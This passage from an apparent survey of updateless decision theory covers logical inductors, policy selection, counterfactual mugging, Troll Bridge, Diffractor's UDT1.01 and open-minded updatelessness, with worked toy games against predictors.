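On day f(n) the digit may still be out of reach. If distant digits look random, the price of "the digit is even" is then about 0.5, and a program that pays is worth the familiar $4,950. The price doesn't have to be that close to one half. If it is q, paying is worth

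10,000q − 100(1 − q),

which is positive as long as q is above about 0.0099. Policy selection therefore comes to favour paying if computing the digit takes more than the market can do by day f(n). If the market has the digit by then, q is close to 0, and the agent chooses to refuse.

Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, an agent takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to leave the open one. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent runs the market to day n, while the predictor runs it only to day g(n), where g(n) is less than n, so the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. Once the agent knows what is in the closed box, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, whether the closed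 box is full or empty. The predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty.

If f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor can run the agent's policy selection itself and respond to the program selected. On day f(n) the agent does not yet know what the predictor will do, but the prices reflect the correlation between the predictor's choice and the agent's. The agent therefore selects a program that takes only the closed box, whatever Mₙ later reveals. Demski adds that the result depends on how the predictor pays. If the sum in the closed box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent should always take only the closed box. If the predictor fills the closed box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the best program takes only the closed box slightly more than 95% of the time. An agent that does so 95.1% of the time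 expects $1,000,049.

The time scales must therefore satisfy f(n) < g(n) < n, with f(n) well below g(n). In the mugging, f(n) must also be less than the time at which the market can compute the coin's outcome. Meeting these conditions helps only if Pₙ contains the right program. If Pₙ contained only "take whichever action Mₙ values most", the agent would take both boxes and get $1,000, however early it made its choice.

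Making f grow more slowly always makes it possible to handle easier coins and weaker predictors, but the agent then chooses by cruder beliefs and takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, since an agent must take wilder possibilities seriously if it is to accept muggings over easy sums. He calls the method a dirty trick because it offers no guidance on how to choose f.

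In the comments on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer, so that an even earlier state, at f(f(n)), decides how to use the state at f(n), which then decides how to use the state at n. Martín Soto replied that more layers give more protection against harmful knowledge but also more silly decisions by the very early selector, and leave open how fast f should grow. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because the agent can choose before it has learned enough or after it has learned too much, and to find the right moment it must already know which information it wants to act on. It could know this only by thinking long and hard, in which case it has already learned everything it meant to set aside, or by happening to start with the right prior.

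A simple case supports Soto. Suppose the market can compute Omega's coin by day 50 but doesn't price the policies sensibly before day 100. Then no value of f(n) works. The case does not show that a good f is rare in the problems an agent is likely to meet, and Soto does not claim this. He concludes that one should study the particular problems and priors one cares about. In the discussion of his own post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argues more broadly that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can settle when the agent's actions should depend on later information, so agents with different priors will settle it differently and may fail to coordinate.

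Another problem, Troll Bridge, arises for every choice of f. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the theorems available at day f(n) included a proof that crossing yields 0, the agent's chosen program would stay put. The agent could then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would yield 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves a statement of this form also proves its second half. The agent therefore eventually proves that crossing yields 0, later if f is slower, and from then on it stays put except when it experiments.

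Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth favors crossing. Demski replied that the proof would probably bankrupt that trader, but agreed that someone should check. If the argument is right, the agent has the better policy in its considered set, has evaluated it, and still loses 5 each time.

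### Looking for a real prior

Garrabrant had tried to avoid needing f by giving the agent an actual prior over mathematics. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. The agent can still use it to reason about arithmetic, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor conditioned on extra axioms behaves like a logical inductor for the larger theory. So the agent could apply the updateless rule with theorems as its observations instead of sense data. It would start from the universal inductor and choose a policy that specifies an action for each set of theorems it might receive.

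Garrabrant reports that the universal inductor does not work for this purpose. It is unsure which axioms are true, but the agent in the mugging has to be unsure what a particular computation will print. In the limit, the inductor's probabilities for strings of bits are at least as high as those of the universal prior, up to a constant factor. A short program prints all the digits of pi, while a string that agrees with pi for a million digits and then departs from it usually takes a longer program. Once the inductor has seen enough digits, it is therefore nearly certain of the distant ones, even without being given any axioms, and has little doubt left about Omega's coin.

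The post *Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what such an agent does. In its version, Omega pays $2 if a distant digit is 1 and the agent would have handed over $1 on a 0. An agent that doesn't know the digit values paying at

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

The universal inductor knows the digit. If the digit is 1, adopting the policy of paying is worth about $2, and Omega will never ask the agent to pay. If the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses. Over many muggings with as many 1s as 0s, the agent averages about $1 per mugging, twice as much as an agent that always pays. The post calls this the best outcome, although Garrabrant wanted to avoid it.

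The two verdicts rest on different views of what Omega does. When the digit is 1, Omega has to find out how the agent would behave if the digit were 0. If Omega holds the agent's chosen policy fixed, the agent gets its $2. If Omega reruns the choice in a simulation with a falsified digit, the simulated agent refuses and the real agent gets nothing.

It isn't clear what falsifying the digit would involve. A universal inductor's traders compute pi by every efficient method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, encrypted ones, and ones that check themselves and report an error if someone tampers with a bit. To deceive them all consistently, Omega would have to change arithmetic everywhere. If it changes only the computations of pi that it recognises, the result depends on how the agent's traders compute pi. Suppose the true digit is 1. An agent whose traders compute pi in a disguised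 form still believes in the simulation that the digit is 1, so it pays and earns the reward. An agent whose traders compute pi openly is deceived, refuses, and earns nothing. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards the way an agent computes rather than its decision. On this view, an agent can handle the hard cases by policy selection, but there is no principled reason to value worlds in which mathematics is different.

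The post also proposes a rule for what an agent may learn before it chooses. Suppose that an agent faces a mugging over a fair bit, on the same terms of $2 and $1, and can first look at another bit that agrees with it 75% of the time. Always paying is worth $0.50. If the agent looks, and commits itself to paying only when the other bit is 1, it expects

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

So the agent does better if it looks, provided that Omega keeps the other bit fixed when it imagines a different result. If Omega would change that bit too, the agent should choose before it looks. In general, with ordinary probabilities, the agent should learn everything that the predictor holds fixed and then choose a policy for the rest. According to the post, the proof does not quite carry over to logical inductors.

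This rule is more informative than "pick a suitable f". For overlooked policies, it implies that searching for more policies does no harm as long as the predictor assumes that the agent has carried out the search. But the agent needs to know what the predictor assumes, and may have to compute to find out, so Soto's objection applies here as well.

A commenter on Soto's post suggests a simpler approach, in which an agent is updateless about observations but updates on all of its own computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, because it can adopt any better policy it finds. The commenter accepts that it would lose logical-coin muggings, but doubts that these are common. Soto replies that computing and observing are not sharply distinct, and that other agents may not show the same restraint and so could exploit an agent that always updates on its computations. Whether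 an agent can instead plan how to react to computations it has not yet done is a separate question.

### Rules that promise a reward

All these proposals need a value for every policy on the agent's list, and a logical inductor can stay wrong forever about a policy that the agent never follows. Garrabrant shows this with a choice between $5 and $10. Suppose one trader holds most of the wealth and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. The bets were conditional on its taking the $10, so they are void, and the trader keeps its money for the next round. The agent can prevent this by trying each option at random now and then, as Demski's agent does. But a single random act may be disastrous. Also, a predictor that can't foresee the random acts doesn't respond to them, so the agent learns what happens when its action has not been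 predicted.

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, an option that the agent does not take has no reward at all, not even an unknown one. Each rule that their agent draws on recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1, and in every round the agent also states its own estimate of what it will get. The theory makes two demands on it:

- The agent must not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates may not be higher on average than its rewards.
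- It must have grounds for the rules it rejects. If a rule promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to keep testing the rule by doing as it recommends. Over these tests, the running total of reward minus promise has to fall without limit.

Suppose that the programs in the safe example run fast enough for rules to use them, and that $1,000 counts as a reward of 1 and $10 as 0.01. An agent that always walks away gets 0.01 and estimates 0.01. The rule "run the program and dial its output", with a promise of 0.99, exceeds that estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Each test earns 1 against a promise of 0.99, so the running total rises and the agent has no grounds for rejecting the rule. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.99. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.99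 on average, which means opening nearly all the safes.

The agent never had to value the million fixed numbers or compare all its policies. It can notice a good policy by testing whether the policy delivers the value promised for it. Garrabrant's agent that takes the $5 would violate the second demand, because it would not test a rule that recommends the $10 and promises its full value.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each rule has some wealth and can't bid more than its promise or its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each rule also receives a small allowance in every round, so that every rule gets a chance. One allowance that meets their conditions gives the i-th rule 1/(t × i²) in round t.

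The wait can be very long. Suppose the rule for opening the safes is number 1,000 and starts with nothing. To outbid the rule that walks away and promises 0.01, it has to save 0.01 from its allowance. The allowance adds up to about a millionth of the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so this takes more than 10⁴³⁰⁰ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) also meets the conditions and cuts the wait to about 25 million rounds. In both cases, the rule is in the set the agent is officially considering from the first round, but the agent may walk away from millions of safes before it first acts on the rule.

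The set also permanently excludes some rules. If it contains every rule computable within a certain time limit, the agent itself needs more time than that limit, apart from trivial cases. Other rules that need as much time as the agent are outside the set too, and the theory has no requirements about them. In this respect, Oesterheld and colleagues' agent is like AIXItl, which ignores programs that run for more than t steps.

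Their agent does well in some problems that involve prediction. It learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and two such agents can learn to cooperate where standard learning methods end in mutual defection. But it isn't updateless, because it aims at the highest reward in the present round. If one option guarantees a certain reward, it learns to get at least that much on average. Suppose Omega repeatedly asks it for $100, each time after the coin has come up tails. Keeping the money is better in every round where it has a choice, so it learns to refuse and never receives the $10,000.

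## Can an agent plan how to react to its own computations?

An updateless agent decides in advance how to respond to anything it may see. But its actions also depend on what it discovers by thinking. If it could decide in advance how to respond to these discoveries too, a policy that it thought of late would cause no trouble, because it would already have decided what to do about it. Diffractor's series *UDT1.01* examines how far an agent can plan in this way.

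### What the table leaves out

Diffractor counts any data that affects the agent's actions as an observation. An observation is plannable if the agent could write down a response to it beforehand, as with a forecast of rain. It is unplanned if the agent couldn't write down a response, or just didn't. The main examples of unplanned observations are numbers the agent works out while choosing its policy, such as the value of making a sandwich when it is in the kitchen but not hungry.

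In counterfactual mugging, the coin is plannable, and the agent's policy includes the line "If tails, pay." The expected gain of $4,950 is unplanned, and no line of the policy mentions it. Yet this result affected the agent's behaviour as much as the coin did, because the agent would have written "refuse" if the result had been minus $4,950.

Putting everything into the prior doesn't help, because an agent with a rich prior has to compute for a long time to find out what it implies. In Demski's policy selection, the selected program has a response to any late prices, but the agent still has no plan for how to react to the early prices it used to select that program.

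Thinking of a policy for the first time is also an unplanned observation, and it is hard to plan for. An agent that doesn't know a digit of pi can still write a policy with ten lines, one for each possible value. But the agent at the safe can't write "if I think of running F and dialling its output, do that" unless it has already thought of doing so. Otherwise, it can only write a general instruction, such as "if I think of a plan that my prior ranks above this one, switch to it".

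### A table that keeps growing

An obvious remedy is to add lines for the computed results. An agent that makes one yes-or-no observation and then chooses between two actions has four tables to choose from. If it computes the expected utility of each to the nearest tenth, on a scale from 0 to 1, each result is one of eleven numbers, so there are 11⁴ = 14,641 possible sets of four results. A table with a response for every combination of observation and results would have 2 × 14,641 = 29,282 lines.

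There are 2²⁹²⁸² such tables, a number with 8,815 digits. To choose one, the agent needs their expected utilities, which are new results that none of the 29,282 lines covers. If the agent adds lines for these, it gets a far larger table and more results that the table leaves out.

Diffractor gives an example of what a line might have to deal with a level up. The agent would need to know how an action affects its expected utility across two worlds, one where it has estimated the action's influence at 0.03 and one where it has estimated it at −0.02. Diffractor admits to having had trouble parsing the sentence that states this example.

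### Impossible, or only unaffordable?

Diffractor concludes that an agent can't plan how to react to everything. To make a plan that isn't garbage, the agent needs data on what would happen if it followed the plan, and it receives this data without having planned how to react to it.

A complete plan can still exist if the agent's memory is finite. Such an agent has only finitely many possible internal states, and its program already determines what it does in each. The program could be written out as a table that covers every computation the agent will ever do. There are finitely many tables of that size, so one of them has the highest expected utility, just as one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies for ten yes-or-no observations does.

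Finding that table would clearly take too much computation, but a faster computer would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the agent could evaluate all 2²⁹²⁸² tables in a second. It would still need a rule for responding to the results, perhaps choosing the table with the highest number. That rule covers every possible list of results, but the agent has not compared it with other rules. If it did, it would need a rule for acting on that comparison. An agent could avoid this only if it knew all the consequences of its beliefs without computing them, since it would then have no results to react to.

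A complete plan exists, but the regress shows that an agent that has to compute can't have chosen all of it by evaluating the alternatives first, so it has to start with some way of reacting that it never chose.

Economists face a version of this problem when they model people who choose imperfectly because thinking takes effort. Choosing a decision procedure takes thought too, so economists have no clear reason to assume that people use the best procedure given the effort involved. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers an agent that can have either $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) might be 0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. The agent can read the definition of f but doesn't know the value of f(1). It could try a calculator, but it may not know whether the calculator can handle the number. It could also buy a book of algorithms to help it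 choose a method. Each new option adds uncertainty, which the agent has further options for resolving.

Lipman asks whether this process can end. He looks for a set of options that includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty, and a set of states that covers its uncertainty about all those options. No such pair exists if any function of the state counts as a possible computation. For every group of states, some computation would report whether the true state is in the group. A set always has more subsets than members (three states form eight groups), so the agent would have more options than states, and there would be too few states to describe its uncertainty about every option.

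Lipman therefore limits how many aspects of its uncertainty an agent can learn about from one computation. Even then, levels numbered one, two, three and so on are generally not enough. A procedure that performs a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end belongs to none of the numbered levels, so the modeller has to add a level after all of them and continue from there. Lipman proves that this process eventually reaches a point where nothing new appears. The numbered levels are enough under stricter limits, for example if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on a bounded number of levels, and procedures have a bounded number of steps.

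Lipman's result is compatible with Diffractor's claim that an agent can't make a complete plan, even though it seems to describe one. The economist, not the agent, climbs through the levels, and the theorem proves that the end point exists without constructing it. The agent takes the option that seems best to it before it has computed anything, based on what Lipman calls a "gut-level" view. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. His agent, like Diffractor's, therefore starts from an unexamined judgement.

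Lipman's agent has at least some impression of every option, unlike the agent at the safe. A modeller could include the overlooked plan by giving it a low perceived value, but this would misdescribe an agent that has no opinion of the plan. Lipman leaves open where the first impressions come from, though he says they should depend on how the problem is presented. Suppose an agent has 45,000 strategies, listed in rows, and the second dominates the first, meaning that it is the better choice whatever happens. The agent will probably notice this, but may well miss it if the second strategy is moved to row 20,000.

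### What an agent gains by waiting

Since some reactions have to stay unplanned, the agent might do best to plan very little and decide when the time comes. The standard argument for this is an inequality. Write x for what the world does, y for what the agent does and f(x, y) for the payoff. Then

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)].

On the left, the agent picks one action and takes it whatever x turns out to be. On the right, the agent finds out x and then picks the best action for that x.

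Suppose x is a fair coin toss and the agent wins 1 for calling it correctly. Either call wins half the time, so the left side is 0.5. If the agent sees the result before calling, it always wins, so the right side is 1. The safe example has the same structure, but x has a million possible values instead of two.

A lookup table can recover the whole difference. "Call heads if you see heads, and tails if you see tails" is a plan that the agent can make before the toss, and it always wins. In general, if g is a table that assigns an action to each x,

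max over g of E[f(x, g(x))] = E[max over y of f(x, y)].

This requires a line in the table for every x. If the coin is the output of a long calculation and the lines list only what the agent sees, an agent with the best table still wins half the time.

The equality also requires that the probabilities of x don't depend on the table. Suppose a host lays out either $100 or nothing, and the agent can take the money and choose whether to leave him $1. The host is good at predicting the agent, and lays out the $100 with probability 0.9 if the agent's policy is to leave the $1 and with probability 0.1 if it isn't. An agent that decides after seeing the $100 does better by keeping all of it, so it expects 0.1 × $100 = $10. An agent whose policy is to leave the dollar expects 0.9 × $99 = $89.10.

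Planning works better than waiting here, but the agent can see this only if it knows how the host's behaviour depends on its policy. Finding that out may take experiments or a long computation, and the agent has not planned how to react to the results. Diffractor describes the task as having to "update towards a good way to be updateless".

He therefore asks for less than a complete plan. In any plannable situation, the agent shouldn't do worse than it would have done by fixing an action in advance and ignoring everything it has since worked out.

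### Choosing algorithms instead of actions

To state this precisely, Diffractor uses policies at three levels. A narrow policy, which is what "policy" has meant up to now, assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each sequence of observations the agent might make. A broad policy is an algorithm that also takes in whatever the agent has worked out. One example is "estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate". A metapolicy assigns a mixture of broad policies to each sequence of observations. For example, if the agent has seen a red light, the metapolicy might prescribe a 70% chance of running one algorithm and a 30% chance of running another.

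The agent's possible histories can be drawn as two trees. The contracted tree branches only on what the agent observes. The expanded tree also branches on what the agent believes after each observation, including its estimated utilities and its guesses about its own behaviour. Suppose the agent makes two yes-or-no observations and has a thousand possible belief states at the start and after each observation. The contracted tree then has four histories, while the expanded tree has 4 × 1,000³, or four billion, so each contracted history corresponds to a billion expanded ones. An earlier self that looks only at the contracted tree might see a later self that pays in 70% of cases, even if the later self follows a definite rule.

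In the original set-up, P(h; π) was a fact about the problem, and every version of the agent knew it. In this one, the tree has no objective probabilities. The agent has only its estimates at each point, which can differ from one point to the next. As Diffractor notes in the opening post of *UDT1.01*, the original theory assumes that the prior contains all the data about the environment from the beginning.

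Two simplifications reduce the amount of data. The first is to assume that when the agent changes one line of its policy, the effect on the chance of any observation doesn't depend on the other lines. For ten steps with two observations and two actions, describing the environment then takes about four million numbers instead of more than 2¹⁰²⁴. The second is to track only how each action affects expected utility, without recording the events that lead to the effect. For example, an agent can believe that keeping secrets tends to help without knowing in which situations it helps. This reduces the count to about two thousand, apart from a constant factor that Diffractor isn't sure of. The count still doubles with each further step.

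### What UDT1.01 does

UDT1.01 is also the name of Diffractor's algorithm. It doesn't look for the best whole policy. Given its guess about how it behaves in general, the agent asks which action would raise expected utility the most if it became slightly more likely to take it here. It then takes that action outright. (When it estimates effects on its past or on branches it isn't in, it uses the beliefs of certain earlier selves.)

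Taking the action outright sounds too crude, but a small game shows why it can work. The agent can accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Never fighting gets 0.5, and always fighting gets 0.

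The slope of this curve is 0.5 − 2p. If the agent believes that it fights 10% of the time, the slope is 0.3, so it fights. If it believes that it fights 40% of the time, the slope is −0.3, so it plays safe. A logical inductor that predicts the agent can't settle on either belief, because the agent's behaviour would refute it. Its estimate eventually hovers around one quarter, and the agent fights about a quarter of the time, even though it never tosses a coin.

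Diffractor found UDT1.01 by applying the same step to algorithms. Given any metapolicy and any sequence of sights, Diffractor asks which broad policy the agent should become slightly more likely to run there. Diffractor claims that, by the agent's own estimates, no broad policy is a better addition than UDT1.01. If so, an agent that already runs UDT1.01 everywhere has no reason to run anything else after any particular sequence of sights.

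UDT1.01 can still miss the best overall policy. Suppose a predictor pays $100 if the agent's policy is to say yes after both a red light and a green one, $50 if it is to say no after both, and nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that expects to say no both times would expect less money if it slightly raised its chance of saying yes after red, since its answers would then sometimes differ. The same holds after green, so it continues to say no and gets $50. It would start to switch after red only if it thought it said yes after green more than a third of the time. The agent could easily describe and follow the $100 policy, but that policy changes both answers, and the agent only evaluates changes to one at a time. Diffractor accepts this limitation in *UDT1.01*, which aims for a local optimum that is probably good in practice and sets aside coordination between branches.

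The result also depends on assumptions that Diffractor calls worryingly strong and promises to discuss later. One appears in the fifth post, in an argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to run the algorithm. The argument assumes that the agent's current estimate of its expected utility matches the average of the estimates it expects to have later.

Diffractor says at the start of the *UDT1.01* series that the attempt to turn the theory into an algorithm didn't quite succeed. In December 2025 the index listed only the first five of ten planned posts, and the introduction still lists the algorithm as coming in the eighth. Without the full algorithm and the proof, readers can check the toy games and the counting arguments but not the main result.

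### Beliefs that can answer later questions

A later self that wants to act on its early beliefs may need a probability for something the early self never considered, so those beliefs can't be an explicit list. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* proposes making them an algorithm that takes a question and returns a probability after further computation.

This further thought could defeat the purpose, since a self with unlimited time to think is no longer early. Diffractor gives the early self time in proportion to the length of the question. If Omega runs its mugging on the trillionth digit of pi, the early self gets time proportional to the dozen or so characters in "1,000,000,000,000". That is far too little to compute the digit, so the early self gives even odds, and the agent pays. If Omega instead uses a sequence that is 0 at every even place and 1 at every odd place, and asks about place 206,892,346,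 the early self can see the answer at once, and the agent refuses. The agent may also refuse if Omega spends several months saying "the 1 + 1 + 1 + …th digit of pi", because the early self can use those months to compute the digit.

Policy selection gave no guidance on how early to choose, but this rule at least draws a line between easy coins and hard ones. One reader of the post thought the line was in the wrong place, and that the important question was whether the agent trusts that Omega hadn't done the computation beforehand and would really have paid.

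An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions in this way. Its traders can look at any price when they place an order, so computing one price requires computing the entire day's list. The list also covers too few sentences, since the number of questions about taking a given action in a given situation grows exponentially with the length of the history. And if traders could bet on every question that might come up, the algorithm would have to add up all those bets to check that no trader had overspent.

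Diffractor's solution is a market in a hotel with infinitely many floors. It works as follows:

1. Each sentence has a room on the floor that matches its length, so a sentence of 50 characters is on floor 50.
2. Each day, traders collect money from a bank on the ground floor and go up, betting on the sentences on each floor as they pass.
3. When they bet, they may use only prices from that floor or lower ones, and only from that day or earlier.
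4. Before leaving a floor, they decide how much of their remaining money to leave there for the next day and how much to take further up.

To find the price a 50-character sentence would have had on day 100, one needs prices from at most 50 floors on 100 days, or at most 5,000 finite calculations, which one can do long after day 100. Traders can't overspend, because on any floor they can use only the money they brought up and the money they left there the day before.

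The construction gives an inductor early beliefs about arbitrary sentences, but Diffractor couldn't combine it with UDT1.01. One obstacle is that traders can't use the prices of long sentences when they bet on short ones, so they can't always profit when today's estimate of expected utility disagrees with the average of later estimates. The argument for rewriting into UDT1.01 relied on traders being able to profit from that disagreement.

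A second obstacle is that traders can push a price to an extreme with very little money. Market prices may then imply that the agent's actions in many remote situations have large effects on its earlier prospects. An agent that believes this can get stuck with terrible early decisions. Diffractor thinks an auction would help, because a trader would have to stake real money on each such claim and would soon run out, but has not worked out the details.

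The third concerns very long sentences. A trader that always leaves some money behind has almost none by the time it reaches the highest floors, where a more patient trader can set absurd prices unopposed. A trader that instead carries a lot of money that far has to wait a very long time to get it back and is inactive on most days. Diffractor is fairly sure that the market on day n can price sentences sensibly up to a length of n times any chosen constant, but the prices of much longer sentences will be garbage.

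### Does an implicit value count as awareness?

Suppose the agent at the safe has beliefs of this sort. It has still gone through the million numbers and is about to take the $10, but its beliefs now determine a value for "run F, then dial its output", because a short calculation would produce one if the agent were asked. That value is near $1,000 if a few seconds' thought is enough to connect F with the safe.

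The computational reading of Fagin and Halpern's logic would count this agent as aware of the plan, although it still gets only $10. In the hotel example, "The agent will get more than $10" is a short sentence, and its price can't depend on the price of a longer sentence about what the agent would get by running F. The market's prices may therefore imply an expected payoff of $10, even though its prices for sentences about the plan imply a value close to $1,000. Diffractor regards this as acceptable in *UDT1.01*. Such an agent can fairly be described as overlooking a policy, because it may expect things to go badly, then consider a particular case and realise that they would probably go well, but the realisation can't change its first guess.

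The agent also has to decide which questions to ask. With ten yes-or-no observations, it could describe any policy in about a thousand binary digits and get a quick estimate of its value, but it would still have 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to ask about.

An implicit value for a policy becomes useful once the agent is aware of the policy, though it doesn't create that awareness. An ordinary inductor gives every unlisted policy the value 0, good or bad. With queryable beliefs, a later self that has thought of the plan can find out how its earlier self would have valued it after a moment's thought. An agent with no concept of a safe can't use this ability, because it can't formulate the query.

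The value is only as reliable as the early market's prices at that length. A policy that needs a very long description may get a meaningless value, and the later self can't tell that it is meaningless by looking at it. Diffractor's remedy is to ensure that an early self believes its prospects depend very little on the agent's actions in remote situations. The later self can then ignore the early beliefs in those situations and consult a more recent version of itself.

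## Once a new policy is found, by which beliefs should it be judged?

With early beliefs of Diffractor's kind, an agent can find out how its earlier self would have valued a plan it has just thought of, but it still has to decide whether to use that value to judge the plan. It could keep its prior and follow the policy that scores best among those it has found. It could treat the discovery as a reason to write a new prior. Or it could stay updateless about the physical world while accepting whatever it has worked out about mathematics. At the safe, all three options lead the agent to run F. They can lead to different actions when someone predicts the agent or when the prior was poor.

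### Keep the prior and go on searching

A commenter on Soto's post about updatelessness proposed the simplest rule, which is to judge every policy by its expected utility under the original prior. The agent keeps looking for better policies while it has time to think, and acts on the best one it has found so far. The commenter suggests that because this standard never changes, many programs could share the search, as traders share the work in a market. The agent should also do at least as well as an updating agent if its search has found the policy of imitating one.

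Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging first thinks of paying after the coin has come up tails and Omega has asked for the money. Under its prior, refusing is worth nothing and paying is worth $4,950, so the agent pays. This policy can still benefit the agent, even though it had no such policy when the coin landed, because Omega predicts what the agent would do on hearing the request, including any thinking it would do at that point. If the request always brings paying to mind, Omega foresees this and pays the $10,000 after heads. If the request brings it to mind only 60% of the time, and Omega correctly foresees whether it will, the agent's expected gain before the toss is 60% of $4,950, or $2,970.

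The rule gives no guidance when the agent conceives of something that its prior does not cover. Soto made this point in reply to the commenter, arguing that a real agent's prior has limits, and that the agent will reach them long before it knows enough to commit itself to anything forever. This is a good reason not to freeze one's list of hypotheses, but it isn't a reason to distrust the prior when judging a new policy whose consequences it does cover.

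### Revise the prior

Open-minded updatelessness is meant for agents whose priors leave things out. Macé and colleagues contrast it with closed-minded updatelessness, in which the agent ignores anything it newly conceives of and sticks to its plan. A closed-minded agent is consistent over time, but it never recovers from an omission in its prior. Sometimes it can't carry out its plan. If it discovers a rule of the game that forbids its planned move, the plan doesn't specify what to do instead.

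The open-minded proposal starts from the moment when the agent decides to be updateless, which Macé and colleagues call time 0. Whenever the agent's awareness grows, it should

1. replace its prior with the one it now thinks it should have held at time 0, over everything it is now aware of, and
2. from then on follow the policy that is best by this new prior, choosing among the available policies, which are those that match what it has done so far.

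The agent therefore judges policies as if it were still at time 0, but it can't choose one that would have required it to act differently in the past.

Macé and colleagues don't specify how to set the new prior. They mention the principle of indifference, which gives every hypothesis the same probability, and reverse Bayesianism, along with the objections to it. They would like the agent to have principles that produce a prior for any state of awareness, and they allow that it may change these principles as it reflects.

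Their main example is Alice's game of Chicken against a predictor. The predictor swerves or dares first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. A normal predictor has foreseen how she would respond to each move, so it swerves if she would meet a dare with a dare, and dares if she would swerve. A crazy predictor dares whatever she would do. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after a dare, and −10 if both dare and they crash. If the predictor is crazy with prior probability p, always daring has an expected value of −10p, as before. Swerving after a dare has a value of −1, because both types of predictor then dare, so it is better if p exceeds 1/10.

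Suppose Alice doesn't think of the possibility of a crazy predictor until the predictor dares. If she uses the principle of indifference to set p to 1/2, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

If she instead decides that p should have been 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5 and she dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one she faces must be crazy, but she dares anyway and they crash. An updating agent would swerve after seeing a dare at any value of p. Under open-minded updatelessness, Alice can learn of a new hypothesis by seeing the dare, but she can't count the dare as evidence for it.

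Alice might have protected herself by reserving some probability for "the hypotheses I have thought of are all wrong". In the discussion under the post, the authors agreed that she should do so and that it might make her more careful. But she would still need a rule for what to do when she thinks of a specific new hypothesis.

Macé and colleagues leave logical unawareness for later work and suggest Pettigrew's framework as a possible tool. Their definition addresses new propositions, so it doesn't directly cover a policy the agent has overlooked for lack of computation. A small change to their game produces such a policy.

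### A policy Alice could have thought of

Suppose Alice knows about both types of predictor from the start and gives the crazy type a probability of 0.2. She can also read the predictor's code when they meet and tell from it which type she is facing. She has compared always daring with swerving after a dare, and has chosen the latter. She hasn't thought of a third policy, which is to dare unless the predictor's code always dares.

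| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve after a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare unless the code always dares | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

With the new policy, a normal predictor foresees that Alice will read its code and dare, so it swerves. A crazy predictor dares, so Alice swerves. Her average payoff is −p, which is better than both −10p and −1 for every p between 0 and 1, so she could recognise the policy as an improvement without any particular opinion about p.

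These figures don't include the utility Alice loses by reading the code, but this loss matters little because she needs to read the code only after a dare, and under this policy only a crazy predictor dares. If reading lowers her utility by c, the policy is worth −p(1 + c). At p = 0.2, this is still better than always swerving after a dare as long as c is below 4.

Alice does not have to change any probabilities when she thinks of the policy. If she follows the open-minded procedure of asking what prior she should have held at time 0, she gets her old prior back, because she already had opinions about both predictors and about what their code would look like. She therefore makes the same choice whether she keeps her prior or revises it. By contrast, when she first thought of crazy predictors, she had to pick a value for p, and her choice of action depended on it.

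The timing of the discovery can still cause trouble. Suppose the policy occurs to Alice only after the predictor has dared. She hasn't moved yet, so the policy matches her past actions and counts as available. If normal predictors foresee everything she will think of, this does no harm, since a normal predictor would have foreseen the idea and swerved. But suppose that a normal predictor foresees how she will choose among the policies she has already considered, and foresees her new idea only with probability s. If it misses the idea, it expects her to swerve, so it dares. She reads its code, sees that it is normal, and dares too. They crash. Adopting the new policy at this point is then worth

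−p − 10(1 − p)(1 − s).

This is better than −1 only if s is above 0.9, whatever p is. If s is 0.5 and p is 0.2, it comes to −4.2.

A policy may be worth less when the agent finds it late, even if it matches everything the agent has done, because the predictor has already acted on a forecast that left it out. The clause about available policies accounts only for the agent's own past actions. The agent can deal with this loss of value without changing its prior, provided the prior covers how well others foresee its discoveries. It should then compare adopting the new policy now with carrying on as before, rather than just comparing the values the two policies would have had at the start.

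### Exploiting a discovery

An opponent may also cause a discovery for its own benefit. In the original version of the game, a normal predictor can foresee that a dare will make Alice think of crazy predictors. If she would then set p above 1/10 and swerve, the normal predictor dares. If the idea had never occurred to her, she would have kept daring and the predictor would have had to swerve.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if, for some prior and some type of adversary,

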